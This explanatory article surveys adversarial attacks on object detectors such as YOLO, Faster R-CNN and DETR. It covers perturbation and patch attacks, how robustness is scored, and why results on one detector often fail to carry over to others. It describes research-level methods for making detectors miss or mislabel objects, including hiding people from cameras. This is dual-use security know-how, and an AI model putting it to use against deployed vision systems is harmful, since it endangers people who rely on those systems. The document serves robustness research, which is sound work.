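# Testing adversarial robustness on one object detector, and whether the results hold for others

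## What does an adversarial test of an object detector measure?

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Cars, robots and surveillance systems use detectors to find people, vehicles and signs. An adversarial attack deliberately alters the image, or an object in the scene, to make the detector err. An adversarial test measures how much accuracy the detector loses under attack. Many researchers test a single detector, often one version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a series of fast detectors that began in 2015. Whether their result holds for other detectors depends partly on what the detectors have in common.

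### How detectors find objects

A detector outputs four numbers for each box, two for its position and two for its height and width. It also outputs a class label and a confidence score, and many detectors compute an objectness score, the probability that the box contains any object. Users normally discard boxes below some confidence threshold. An attack can therefore make an object disappear from the results without changing its box, by lowering the score below the threshold.

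A detector's backbone turns the image into features, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a long list of numbers about one region of the picture. A head turns the features into boxes, classes and scores. Many designs put a few layers between them, called the neck, which combine features from several scales. Developers commonly train the backbone on image classification before training the whole detector on boxes. Two detectors can share a backbone and have quite different heads. For example, *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a detector called DETR and compared it with the older Faster R-CNN on the same two backbones, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

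Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) is the standard two-stage detector. In its first stage, a small network slides over the feature grid and proposes regions that may contain an object. At every position it starts from nine anchors, which are reference boxes in three sizes and three aspect ratios. For each anchor it computes an objectness score and a correction that moves and stretches the anchor towards a nearby object. A typical grid has about 2,400 positions, so each image has over 21,000 anchors. The best few hundred corrected boxes, called region proposals, go on to the second stage, which assigns each one a class and adjusts its edges again.

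One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original YOLO, which divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and assigns each object to the cell that contains its centre. Each cell predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities, so a single pass produces 98 boxes. The one-stage detectors SSD and RetinaNet instead predict classes and corrections for a dense set of anchors. YOLO adopted anchors in its second version.

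Later designs dropped anchor boxes again. FCOS predicts a class and a box directly at each location of the feature grid, and YOLOX is an anchor-free detector built on the YOLOv3 architecture. Ultralytics, which developed several recent YOLO versions, also made YOLOv8 anchor-free.

All these designs tend to produce several boxes for one object. The usual way to remove the duplicates is non-maximum suppression, which runs after the network has finished. For each class, it keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. It works only from scores and overlaps, without using the image, and some attacks exploit this.

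DETR does not need anchors or non-maximum suppression. It passes the backbone's features through a transformer, a network whose attention layers relate every position in the image to every other. The transformer also receives a fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, and for each query it outputs either one box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm matches each true object to exactly one query, choosing the pairing with the lowest total error. The remaining queries are trained to produce "no object", so the model learns not to predict the same object twice.

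DINO, a successor to DETR that will come up often, keeps this scheme and changes how the queries start and how they learn. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, list among its additions a form of denoising, a technique in which the model practises on deliberately distorted copies of the true boxes. (A self-supervised training method also bears the name DINO. It is unrelated to the detector.)

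The name of a detector family can cover different designs. Winter, Martini and colleagues, whose 2026 benchmark of attacks supplies several definitions below, classify DETR as a one-stage anchor-free detector, which is correct but groups it with FCOS, a different design. "YOLO" now covers several designs too. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 can run without non-maximum suppression, and according to Sapkota and Karkee (2025), in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, the larger YOLO27 models use object queries and a transformer decoder while the smaller ones remain convolutional. A paper that reports a test "on YOLO" therefore has to name the version and the model size.

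### The attack as an optimisation

Training a detector means adjusting its weights θ to make a loss small. The loss L(x, θ, y) measures how far the detector's output on image x lies from the correct answer y. It normally adds up an error in the classes, an error in the box coordinates and an error in objectness. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to make the same loss large. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write the task as

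$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\theta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

Here δ is the perturbation, the change to each pixel. Adding it to the input gives the adversarial example x + δ, which is altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that a model makes an error on it. The perturbation budget ε is the limit on ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128. People often don't notice changes of that size.

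Attackers usually search for δ using the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, cuts any pixel change larger than ε back to ε, then computes a new gradient and repeats. This procedure, called projected gradient descent, finds a damaging δ, but rarely with proof that it is the worst one. A detector that keeps half its accuracy under this attack might keep less under a better one, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy.

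Perturbation budgets (ε) are not always comparable between papers. Winter and colleagues point out that ε limits the total change to the image in one attack, EBAD, but only the change at each optimisation step in another, CAA. A third attack, OSFD, produced changes of up to 7 with ε set to 5.

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one area of the image or object. The change δ must be zero outside that area, but inside it the pixels can usually take any value, and the attacker normally doesn't try to hide it. The attacker optimises the pattern much as before, but often for many images at once, so that a single patch works on all of them.

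Patches are the natural choice for physical attacks, where someone prints the pattern and puts it on a shirt, a car or a sign. A printed patch has to keep working when the light, distance and viewing angle change. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that attackers usually handle this by averaging the loss over many simulated changes while optimising the patch. Some attackers also add penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for abrupt pixel-to-pixel noise that a camera would blur.

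### What the attacker wants

A classifier gives one label per image, so an attack on it either works or does not. A detector can go wrong in more ways:

- **Vanishing:** the detector misses an object that is there. The attacker lowers the objectness or class scores of the boxes around it.
- **Fabrication:** the detector reports objects that do not exist. The attacker raises the scores of empty boxes.
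- **Mislabelling:** the detector finds the object and gives it the wrong class, sometimes a class that the attacker has chosen.
- **Shifting:** the label is right and the box is in the wrong place.

Many attacks raise the whole training loss without controlling which mixture of errors results. A few are designed to slow the detector, for example by creating so many false boxes that non-maximum suppression takes too long.

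The attacker's aim determines which part of the detector the attack targets. Daedalus, a fabrication attack, shrinks the predicted boxes until they stop overlapping, so non-maximum suppression does not delete them. Another attack, R-AP, disrupts the region proposal network, which Faster R-CNN has but one-stage detectors such as YOLOv3 lack. The resulting images can still be run through a detector without a region proposal network, but the attack was not optimised for that detector.

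### What the attacker knows

An attacker who uses gradients computes the attack on a source model (many papers call it the surrogate) and then tests it on a target model. In a white-box attack, the source and target are the same model, and the attacker optimises the attack directly against its weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the target's weights or gradients, but may send it images and learn from the boxes it returns, or compute the attack on another model and hope that it also works on the target. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the target, such as its architecture but not its weights.

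An attack transfers when it succeeds on a target other than its source. Some kinds of transfer are much harder than others. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish, among others, transfer to a model with different training data, to a model with a different backbone but otherwise the same design, and to a different detection algorithm, as from SSD to Faster R-CNN. An attacker can also optimise against several source models at once, in the hope that whatever fools all of them will fool an unknown one.

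A white-box test and a transfer test measure different things, even with the same images and the same perturbation budget. A white-box attack fits the perturbation to the target detector's own weaknesses. In a transfer test, the target's accuracy also depends on the model used to create the attack, so a small loss of accuracy may mean either that the target is robust or only that the attack was made for a different model.

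### Training against attacks

Adversarial training is the defence that Winter and colleagues call the most effective and the most researched. The developer trains the model on adversarial examples along with, or in place of, ordinary images. In its standard form this joins the two optimisations above into one min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\theta,y)\Big].$$

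The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that most increases the current model's loss on each training image. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on those perturbed images. The two steps alternate, and the method takes a lot of computation because the attacks must be recomputed as the weights change. A variant that needs less computation generates a set of adversarial examples once and adds it to the training data.

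Developers choose the value of ε in this formula. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and larger values train the model against stronger attacks. By varying ε, developers can produce several versions of one detector with the same architecture but different robustness levels, meaning how strongly each version resists attack. The training budget ε only loosely determines this level. A detector trained against pixel changes of up to 4 has not been trained against changes of 16 or against patches, so its resistance to those has to be measured with a test.

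### From boxes to a score

Most tests report mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for object detectors. Its calculation starts with the intersection over union (IoU) of a predicted box and the true box, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and the prediction is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is about 0.67.

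A prediction counts as a true positive if its class is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Otherwise it is a false positive. A second prediction for an object the detector has already found is also a false positive. Precision is the share of predictions that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found.

Now take a small test set with four people in it. The detector returns five boxes labelled "person", here in order of confidence:

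| Confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | true positive | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | false positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | true positive | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | false positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each person found adds 0.25 to recall, so the area is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The fourth person, whom the detector missed, adds nothing. If the detector under attack finds only one of the four people and ranks a false detection above that person, precision at the correct detection is 1/2 and average precision falls to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes.

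The last false positive in the table did not lower the detector's score, because it came after the last true positive. For the same reason, an attack that fills an image with low-confidence phantom objects may barely change mAP. The score also depends on the IoU threshold. The box that sat 20 pixels off passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.75, so an attack that shifts boxes can look harmless or severe depending on the threshold. Winter and colleagues note that researchers generally use 0.5, while Nguyen and colleagues define mAP as an average over several thresholds, so "mAP" can refer to two different scores.

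The relative mAP drop accounts for differences in detectors' accuracy on clean images by dividing the mAP lost under attack by the clean mAP. If mAP falls from 80% to 20%, the relative drop is (80 − 20)/80 = 75%. A weaker detector that falls from 40% to 10% has the same relative drop, even though it lost 30 points rather than 60 and the first detector still has the higher mAP under attack. Anyone choosing a detector to deploy therefore needs the remaining mAP as well as the relative drop.

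The other common figure is the attack success rate, the share of cases in which an attack achieves its aim. EBAD succeeds when the chosen object receives the attacker's label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. ShiftAttack, which displaces boxes, succeeds when the object has lost every correct box but kept a misplaced one with the right label. Nguyen and colleagues cite a vanishing attack that succeeds only if no box remains in the image. An attack that hides nine out of ten people in every photograph would score 0% by that definition, but 90% if the researcher counted people. Partly because success rates are so hard to compare across papers, Winter and colleagues propose two further scores, one for localisation and one for classification.

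## What does a result on one detector leave unknown?

A researcher attacks one detector and its mAP collapses. Readers may take that result as evidence for any of four claims:

- An attacker can fool this model.
- Attack A is stronger than attack B.
- Detectors of this kind are robust, or fragile.
- Systems already in use are at risk.

Testing one detector is enough to prove that an attacker can fool that model. It can also show that attack A does more damage than attack B, but only on that model and with the settings of that test. To support a claim about a kind of detector, researchers need to test several of that kind. Claims about systems in use require evidence about cameras, image processing and the attacker's access, which an mAP figure doesn't provide.

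### The case for testing a single model

A result on one detector can show that this detector has a serious weakness, whether or not others share it. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a family of white-box attacks named for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient". To make the detector miss objects, the attacker sets "no objects" as the correct answer and changes the image to lower the detector's ordinary training loss for that answer. In ten steps, with no pixel changing by more than about 8 on the 0–255 scale, this cut the mAP of one YOLOv3 model from 83.43% to 0.31% on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

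A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because a better attack may exist. Nguyen and colleagues ran the mislabelling attack EBAD against DETR with full access to the model and measured a relative mAP drop of 8.01%. When they computed the attack on RetinaNet instead, DETR lost slightly more, 8.81%. The attack with full access therefore can't have found DETR's worst case. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked a DETR with the same ResNet-50 backbone and a slightly smaller perturbation budget, 8 rather than 10. Its mAP fell from 42.1% to 0.97%, a relative drop of about 98%. Some of the difference comes from the attackers' aims, since changing the label of a chosen object need not lower mAP much, but DETR was still far less robust than the 8% drop alone would suggest.

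Testers who have a detector's weights can search seriously for the worst case. Winter and colleagues wanted attacks that fitted the model they were defending, so they mostly used white-box attacks to produce images for adversarial training. Similarly, a company about to release one detector with fixed weights will probably learn more from a strong attack on that detector than from a dozen attacks computed on other models.

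Testing also takes a lot of computing time. Winter and colleagues measured 17 seconds per image for EBAD, 44 for OSFD and 84 for CAA on one graphics card. The VOC 2007 test set has 4,952 photographs, so a full run takes roughly 23, 61 or 116 hours, and each additional source model requires another run. To save time and money, Nguyen and colleagues used 500 photographs instead of 5,000 when they paired seven source models with seven targets.

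Testing finished images on extra target models takes far less computing time than computing attacks on extra source models. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a wider comparison by the TOG team, detectors took between 0.02 and 0.14 seconds to process an image. Even at 0.14 seconds each, all 4,952 photographs take less than twelve minutes. Computing time is therefore a good reason to compute attacks on only a few source models, but not to test the finished images on only one target.

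### How often researchers stay within one family

Winter and colleagues tabulate twelve recent attacks and the detector families each team used. Four teams used only YOLO. Three of these worked on patches: AdvART hides people, another patch hides vehicles from drones, and a third creates false detections in aerial photographs. The fourth attack, Phantom Sponges, adds the same perturbation to every image and fills the results with objects that don't exist. Each team tried three or four YOLO models, such as YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5, but these tests provide no evidence about R-CNN or transformer detectors.

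Some earlier studies also used a single model, and it was not always a version of YOLO. A longer list in the same work covers 39 attacks and names only one detector for eight of them: Faster R-CNN for five, YOLOv2 for two and Tiny YOLO for one.

Researchers often choose a detector because the attack code already runs on it. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tested printed patches on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 because frameworks for generating patches against them already existed. They considered lighter YOLO versions, which suit small devices better, but adapting the code would have taken too much work. Winter and colleagues describe the same obstacle for EBAD, CAA and OSFD, whose code depends on old software that lacks recent detectors. The detectors in the literature are therefore a convenience sample. YOLOv3, which dates from 2018, is one of the two most heavily tested, but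 we can infer little from that about how many people still deploy it.

### Ranking attacks on one detector

A new attack usually comes with a table in which it beats older ones. If the table covers one detector, the order may not survive a change of detector. In their wider comparison, Chow and colleagues computed four attacks on Faster R-CNN and then gave the same altered images to other models. DAG changes the labels of region proposals, R-AP disrupts the proposals themselves, and UEA trains a separate network to generate the altered images. The table gives the mAP that remained, in percent:

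| Attack computed on Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 67.37 | 76.11 | 83.43 |
| TOG | 2.64 | 75.80 | 79.47 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 75.15 | 81.21 |
| R-AP | 4.78 | 75.77 | 81.80 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 47.08 | 51.92 |

UEA is by far the weakest of the four attacks on Faster R-CNN, but it is the only one that does much damage to SSD300 and YOLOv3.

UEA changed pixels by up to 87 on the 0–255 scale, against 8 for TOG, and its distortion is much easier to see, so this does not make it the better attack. Its poor result on Faster R-CNN is also not quite fair, because UEA generates images of 300 × 300 pixels, which the team had to enlarge to 600 × 600 for this test. When Faster R-CNN ran at 300 × 300, UEA reduced its mAP to 3.86%.

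The number of steps can also change which attack is stronger, even on one detector. Nguyen and colleagues compared EBAD with the untargeted version of TOG, which raises the whole training loss, on Faster R-CNN. With one step, EBAD was stronger, cutting mAP from 58.1% to 44.0%, while TOG cut it to 48.3%. After ten steps, TOG had cut mAP to 25.8% and EBAD to 45.1%. The order changed in the same way on YOLOv3. So "A is stronger than B" is a reasonable conclusion from one detector if the claim also names the detector, the budget, the number of steps and the image size.

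### Attacks built for one design

An attacker's loss function refers to particular outputs of a network, and these differ even between versions of YOLO. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, optimised patches that hide people from 28 detectors. They followed one general procedure, but had to change the score that the patch lowers:

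| Detector | Score that the patch lowers |
|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | The highest objectness score over all anchor boxes |
| YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR | The highest class score over all boxes |
| YOLOv10 | The highest score from one head plus the highest score from a second head |

(YOLO-NAS is a YOLO whose layout came from an automated search. RT-DETR is a fast transformer detector.)

Code written for YOLOv7 needs an objectness score, which YOLOv8 does not produce. YOLOv10 raises a different problem because its developers train two heads at once. One head trains on several predictions per object, which gives it more to learn from. The other learns to make exactly one prediction per object, so the detector can run without non-maximum suppression. Users normally run only the second head. A patch that lowered only the first head's scores might not change the boxes users see, so Bayer and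 colleagues added the two heads' scores together.

They also took every score before the sigmoid function maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A confident detection has a sigmoid output near 1, where the function is almost flat and gives the attacker hardly any gradient to follow.

These adjustments are sensible, but they complicate comparisons. If a patch made on YOLOv10 works better than one made on YOLOv7, the cause may be the network or the different loss. Researchers can separate the two only by testing several versions and also varying the loss within a version.

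Other attacks need a component that many detectors lack. DAG and R-AP both work through the region proposal network. In DAG, the attacker first loosens the network's suppression step, so that it deletes a proposal only if it overlaps another by more than 90%, and then pushes each of the many surviving proposals towards a wrong label. A detector without region proposals has nothing for this attack to relabel. Winter and colleagues note that an attacker can compute Phantom Sponges only on a YOLO detector. That attack aims partly to slow the target by overloading non-maximum suppression, a step that Faster R-CNN and SSD also have but DETR does not.

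Attacks on transformers can be just as specific. The attack by Jayasundara and colleagues targets the encoder, the part of DETR and DINO that refines the backbone's features before any query reads them. There, a set of attention weights controls how much information each grid position takes from the others. The attack has three steps:

1. Run the clean image through the detector and find the grid positions inside confidently detected boxes.
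2. Write down a corrupted set of attention scores for those positions, for example one that spreads attention evenly over everything.
3. Use projected gradient descent to change the pixels until the real attention scores come close to the corrupted ones.

The loss contains no boxes, labels or confidence scores. An attacker could not compute it on a purely convolutional detector such as YOLOv3. On DINO with a large Swin transformer as its backbone, an attack using this loss reduced mAP from 56.8% to 1.44%, while the strongest earlier attack reduced it to 7.3%.

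That result shows that resistance to attacks computed on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN is not evidence that transformer detectors are robust in general. In the seven-detector benchmark by Winter and colleagues, a DINO with the same type of backbone lost at most 40.2% of its mAP to such attacks, and usually far less. The attention attack, computed on DINO itself, removed 97.5%. The two figures come from different photographs and definitions of mAP, so the exact gap means little.

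An attack can lose most of its effect even on a detector of the same design if the backbone is different. Chow and colleagues tested two YOLOv3 models, one with the usual Darknet-53 backbone and one with MobileNet, a smaller network for devices with little computing power. The TOG attack reduced either model's mAP to below 1% when they computed it on that model. Images computed on the Darknet version lowered the MobileNet version's mAP only from 71.84% to 60.13%, and images computed on the MobileNet version lowered the Darknet version's mAP from 83.43% to 74.62%.

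Whether YOLOv3 with MobileNet appears fragile or robust also depends on the attack used to test it. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, white-box EBAD reduced its mAP by 43.38%, compared with 22.83% for the Darknet version. But attacks computed on other detectors reduced its mAP by only 4.41% on average, the smallest loss among the seven models tested.

### Same name, different weights

"YOLOv3" is the name of an architecture, and several teams have trained their own models from it. MMDetection, an open-source library of detectors with ready-trained weights, includes one. The developers of TOG use another. Winter and colleagues tried the TOG attacks on both and found very different results. The mAP figures below are theirs, in percent, and the relative drops follow from them:

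| Version of TOG | TOG developers' YOLOv3: mAP | Relative drop | MMDetection's YOLOv3: mAP | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.72 | | 75.84 | |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 97.6 | 59.47 | 21.6 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 52.9 | 68.15 | 10.1 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 78.1 | 66.87 | 11.8 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | 20.53 | 73.9 | 70.24 | 7.4 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 79.1 | 69.68 | 8.1 |

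For the untargeted attack, the relative drop is (78.72 − 1.88)/78.72 = 97.6% on the developers' model and (75.84 − 59.47)/75.84 = 21.6% on MMDetection's. A reader who saw only the first result would conclude that YOLOv3 is highly vulnerable to TOG, while one who saw only the second might think it is fairly robust.

Winter and colleagues treat this as a failure of transfer between two implementations of the same model. TOG follows the gradients of one set of weights, and a separately trained set has different gradients. It is less clear why these two models differ so much. MMDetection's weights come from training on COCO, a larger photograph collection with 80 object classes, whereas the TOG team trained models on both VOC and COCO. The models may also differ in input size or how they prepare an image, and the comparison does not separate these causes.

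Nguyen and colleagues computed the untargeted TOG attack directly on the weights of MMDetection's YOLOv3 and cut its mAP on COCO from 52.8% to 21.7%. The model is therefore not simply resistant to TOG, and the 59.47% in the table is due in good part to the mismatch between source and target.

Even two white-box tests of the same architecture can give different results. Chow and colleagues reduced the mAP of their own COCO-trained YOLOv3 from 54.16% to 3.52%, compared with 21.7% in Nguyen and colleagues' test. Both attacks used ten steps, and Chow and colleagues' budget was slightly smaller. The weights could explain the difference, but so could the step size or some detail of the attack code.

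Weights also change over time. Nguyen and colleagues warn that libraries supply different weights for the same architecture and sometimes update them, and they give the exact version of MMDetection they used, 3.3.0. Users also change weights when they train a downloaded model further on their own images. Winter and colleagues did this to YOLOv3 with non-adversarial VOC photographs. Its mAP under EBAD with a budget of 10 rose from 22.0% to 48.7%, while its clean mAP stayed at 75.8%. They suggest that training on photographs similar to the test set made the model more robust. But the test images may have been made by attacking the original weights, and the extra training may then only have made the target less similar to the model that was attacked.

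### Same weights, different image size

A detector normally resizes each photograph before processing it, and users can often choose the size. Chow and colleagues computed TOG on YOLOv3 at 416 × 416 pixels, then tested it on the same weights at other sizes. The mAP under attack was 0.56% at the original size, 11.02% at 448 × 448 and 25.26% at 352 × 352. Clean mAP barely changed, so the attack still did great damage at the new sizes, but it no longer reduced mAP almost to zero. R-AP weakened much more. On Faster R-CNN it left an mAP of 4.78% at 600 × 600 and 53.21% at 700 × 700, where the clean mAP was 67.91%.

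Shrinking the image weakened the TOG attacks more than enlarging it did, because a smaller image has fewer pixels to hold the fine pattern the attacker calculated. The team resized images by copying existing pixel values, because they found that this preserved the pattern best. Smoother methods, which blend neighbouring pixels, would probably have weakened the attacks further.

AFOG, an attack that its developers designed for transformer detectors, shows how much this can matter. It learns which regions of an image are most vulnerable and concentrates the changes there. Winter and colleagues computed the attack on DETR, with pixel changes of up to 30, and tested it on the same model. DETR's mAP fell from 80.3% on clean images to 13.23%. When they resized the attacked images to the photographs' original dimensions and tested again, mAP was 66.56%. The relative drop shrank from about 83% to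 about 17%, though the detector's weights had not changed.

This happens because AFOG first resizes each photograph and calculates its changes on the resized copy. Returning that copy to the original dimensions blends or discards pixels, which partly erases the differences AFOG added between neighbouring pixels. If the copy was larger than the photograph, as it usually is when DETR processes small VOC images, it has to be shrunk, and shrinking also weakened TOG more than enlarging did.

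The relevant figure depends on what the attacker can do. The 13.23% score applies if the attacker can insert data after the resizing step, and the 66.56% score applies if they can only supply a photograph in its original dimensions. The higher score does not show that DETR is safe from the second kind of attacker, who could account for the resizing when optimising the attack, much as patch designers account for changes in light and viewing angle.

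### From a tested model to a deployed system

Claims about systems in use face all of these difficulties, as well as those of operating in the physical world. Chow and colleagues introduced TOG with the example of a roadside or vehicle camera connected to a small computer that fails to recognise a pedestrian. Their experiments, however, used stored benchmark photographs, a desktop graphics card and full access to the detector's weights. To attack such a system live, someone would have to alter the images between the camera and the detector, and do it quickly. The vanishing attack took 0.37 seconds per image on the MobileNet version of YOLOv3. In that time, a camera recording 30 frames a second captures about eleven frames.

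To work within the time limit, the team used a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker prepares in advance and adds to every image. Preparing it for this model took eight hours, and adding it to an image took just over a thousandth of a second. It was weaker than the image-by-image attack, reducing mAP to 20.44% rather than 0.58%. The attacker still needed the model's weights to prepare the pattern, and a way to change the camera's output to add it.

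An attacker can use a printed patch without breaking into the system, but the patch has to work when seen through a camera. Schack and colleagues put a printed patch for YOLOv3 into an indoor scene and compared it with the same patch inserted by software. The detector's mAP was 0.40 when they coloured the scene with a lamp, but 0.14 when they imitated that colour change digitally as closely as they could, so the digital test greatly overstated the patch's effectiveness. The digital patch also worked at every brightness level they tried, while the printed one stopped working once the camera overexposed the image. The printed patch also failed when they turned it more than about 20 degrees in its own plane or placed it too far from the object.

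They describe their patches as specific to the networks they were made for and not transferable. That may be true of these patches, but Bayer and colleagues found that many of theirs did transfer between detectors, so it isn't safe to assume it of patches in general. The physical results come from one fixed arrangement of household objects and a picture of a person, seen mostly through a single webcam, so the gap of 0.26 between the lamp test and its digital imitation can't be used to correct digital results in general. A street camera running YOLOv3 would have different lighting, distances and image processing, and quite possibly different weights.

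## Why do adversarial examples transfer between models, and when do they fail to?

Many of the patches that Bayer and colleagues made for one detector also worked on others, while the TOG images that Chow and colleagues computed on Faster R-CNN had little effect on SSD300 or YOLOv3. Most attempts to explain such differences come from research on image classifiers, which are simpler to analyse than detectors, and researchers can train many small ones with little compute.

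### Early experiments

Researchers noticed transfer as soon as they began to study adversarial examples in deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had layers of the same sizes, while B had larger ones. For each test digit they searched for the smallest change that made A misread it, then gave the altered digits to B and C. The table shows the share of digits that each network misread, with the average size of the change on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

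| Change to the digits | B (same data as A, different layers) | C (different data, same layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A, about 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest change that makes A mislabel an image only just crosses A's decision boundary, the border between images that A labels differently, so it often doesn't reach another network's boundary. Enlarging the change made B mislabel most digits and C mislabel many, though fewer than B. C had the same design as A but had trained on none of the same digits. The two YOLOv3 models that TOG affected so differently also shared a design but not their weights.

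Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that attacks also transfer between different kinds of model. They computed adversarial images of digits on logistic regression, which weights the pixels and adds them up. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of these images and a decision tree 87.42%. Deep networks were the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the model used to compute the attack. Some of that variation comes from the size of the perturbations, since those computed on a decision tree were only about a tenth as large as most of the others.

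They then attacked commercial classification services from Amazon and Google without knowing what models these companies used. For each service, they used 800 queries to train a logistic regression model to imitate its answers, then computed adversarial images against that model. Amazon's service misclassified 96.19% of these images and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

MNIST is an easy task, so Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) repeated the exercise in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose 100 photographs that five networks all classified correctly: three sizes of ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They measured each change by its root mean square, a kind of average over all pixels, on the 0–255 scale. With changes of about 23, networks other than the one used to create the changes still classified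 5% to 39% of the images correctly, compared with 67% to 86% for random noise of the same size. With changes between 1.2 and 1.6, the attack still fooled the network used to create them every time, but the other networks classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly.

Transfer between two models can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. ResNet-152 correctly classified 39% of the adversarial images computed on GoogLeNet, while GoogLeNet correctly classified only 11% of those computed on ResNet-152.

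### Why a chosen label rarely transfers

Those attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label. Liu and colleagues found that targeted images always fooled the network they were made on, but other networks gave the chosen label for at most 4% of them. Raising the size of the image changes from about 23 to about 31 did not help.

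To see why, they took one photograph of an anemone fish and changed it along a plane defined by two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one. They then recorded each network's label at every point of the plane. All five networks gave the correct label in a region around the original photograph, and the edges of these regions nearly coincided. A change that moves the image out of one network's region therefore usually moves it out of the others' too, which is all an untargeted attack requires. Farther out, the networks gave different wrong labels. No network used more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane, so a targeted attack confined to the plane could not reach most labels.

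A count over many images supports the result from the plane through one photograph, which is weak evidence on its own. Liu and colleagues computed single-step attacks on VGG-16 and looked at the images that fooled two networks at once. The two networks gave the same wrong label for only 13% to 43% of these images, depending on the pair and the attack.

Something similar probably holds for detectors. An attacker who wants to hide a person only has to push the person's scores below a threshold, but getting the person labelled as a traffic light requires raising the traffic-light score above all others in a network the attacker has never seen. Mislabelling attacks with a chosen label, such as EBAD, should therefore transfer less well than vanishing attacks with the same budget.

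### The role of gradients

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like linear models. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so many small changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in the output. If an attacker changes each of n pixels by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the weights have an average size of m, the output rises by εmn. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.25, the rise is 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6.

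This reasoning led to the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by ε in a single step, following the sign of the gradient. The same reasoning also suggested why adversarial examples transfer. If two models have learned similar weights, a perturbation that lines up with one set will line up with the other.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this idea into a formula. Write L_s for the loss of the source model and L_t for the loss of the target. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss changes roughly in proportion to its gradient:

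$$L_t(x+\delta)\approx L_t(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla L_t(x).$$

The attacker doesn't know ∇L_t, so they follow the source's gradient instead. If the budget ε limits the total length of δ, the best choice under the same approximation is

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla L_s}{\|\nabla L_s\|}.$$

Putting this δ into the first expression gives the rise in the target's loss:

$$\Delta L_t\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla L_s\cdot\nabla L_t}{\|\nabla L_s\|}=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L_t\|\cos\theta .$$

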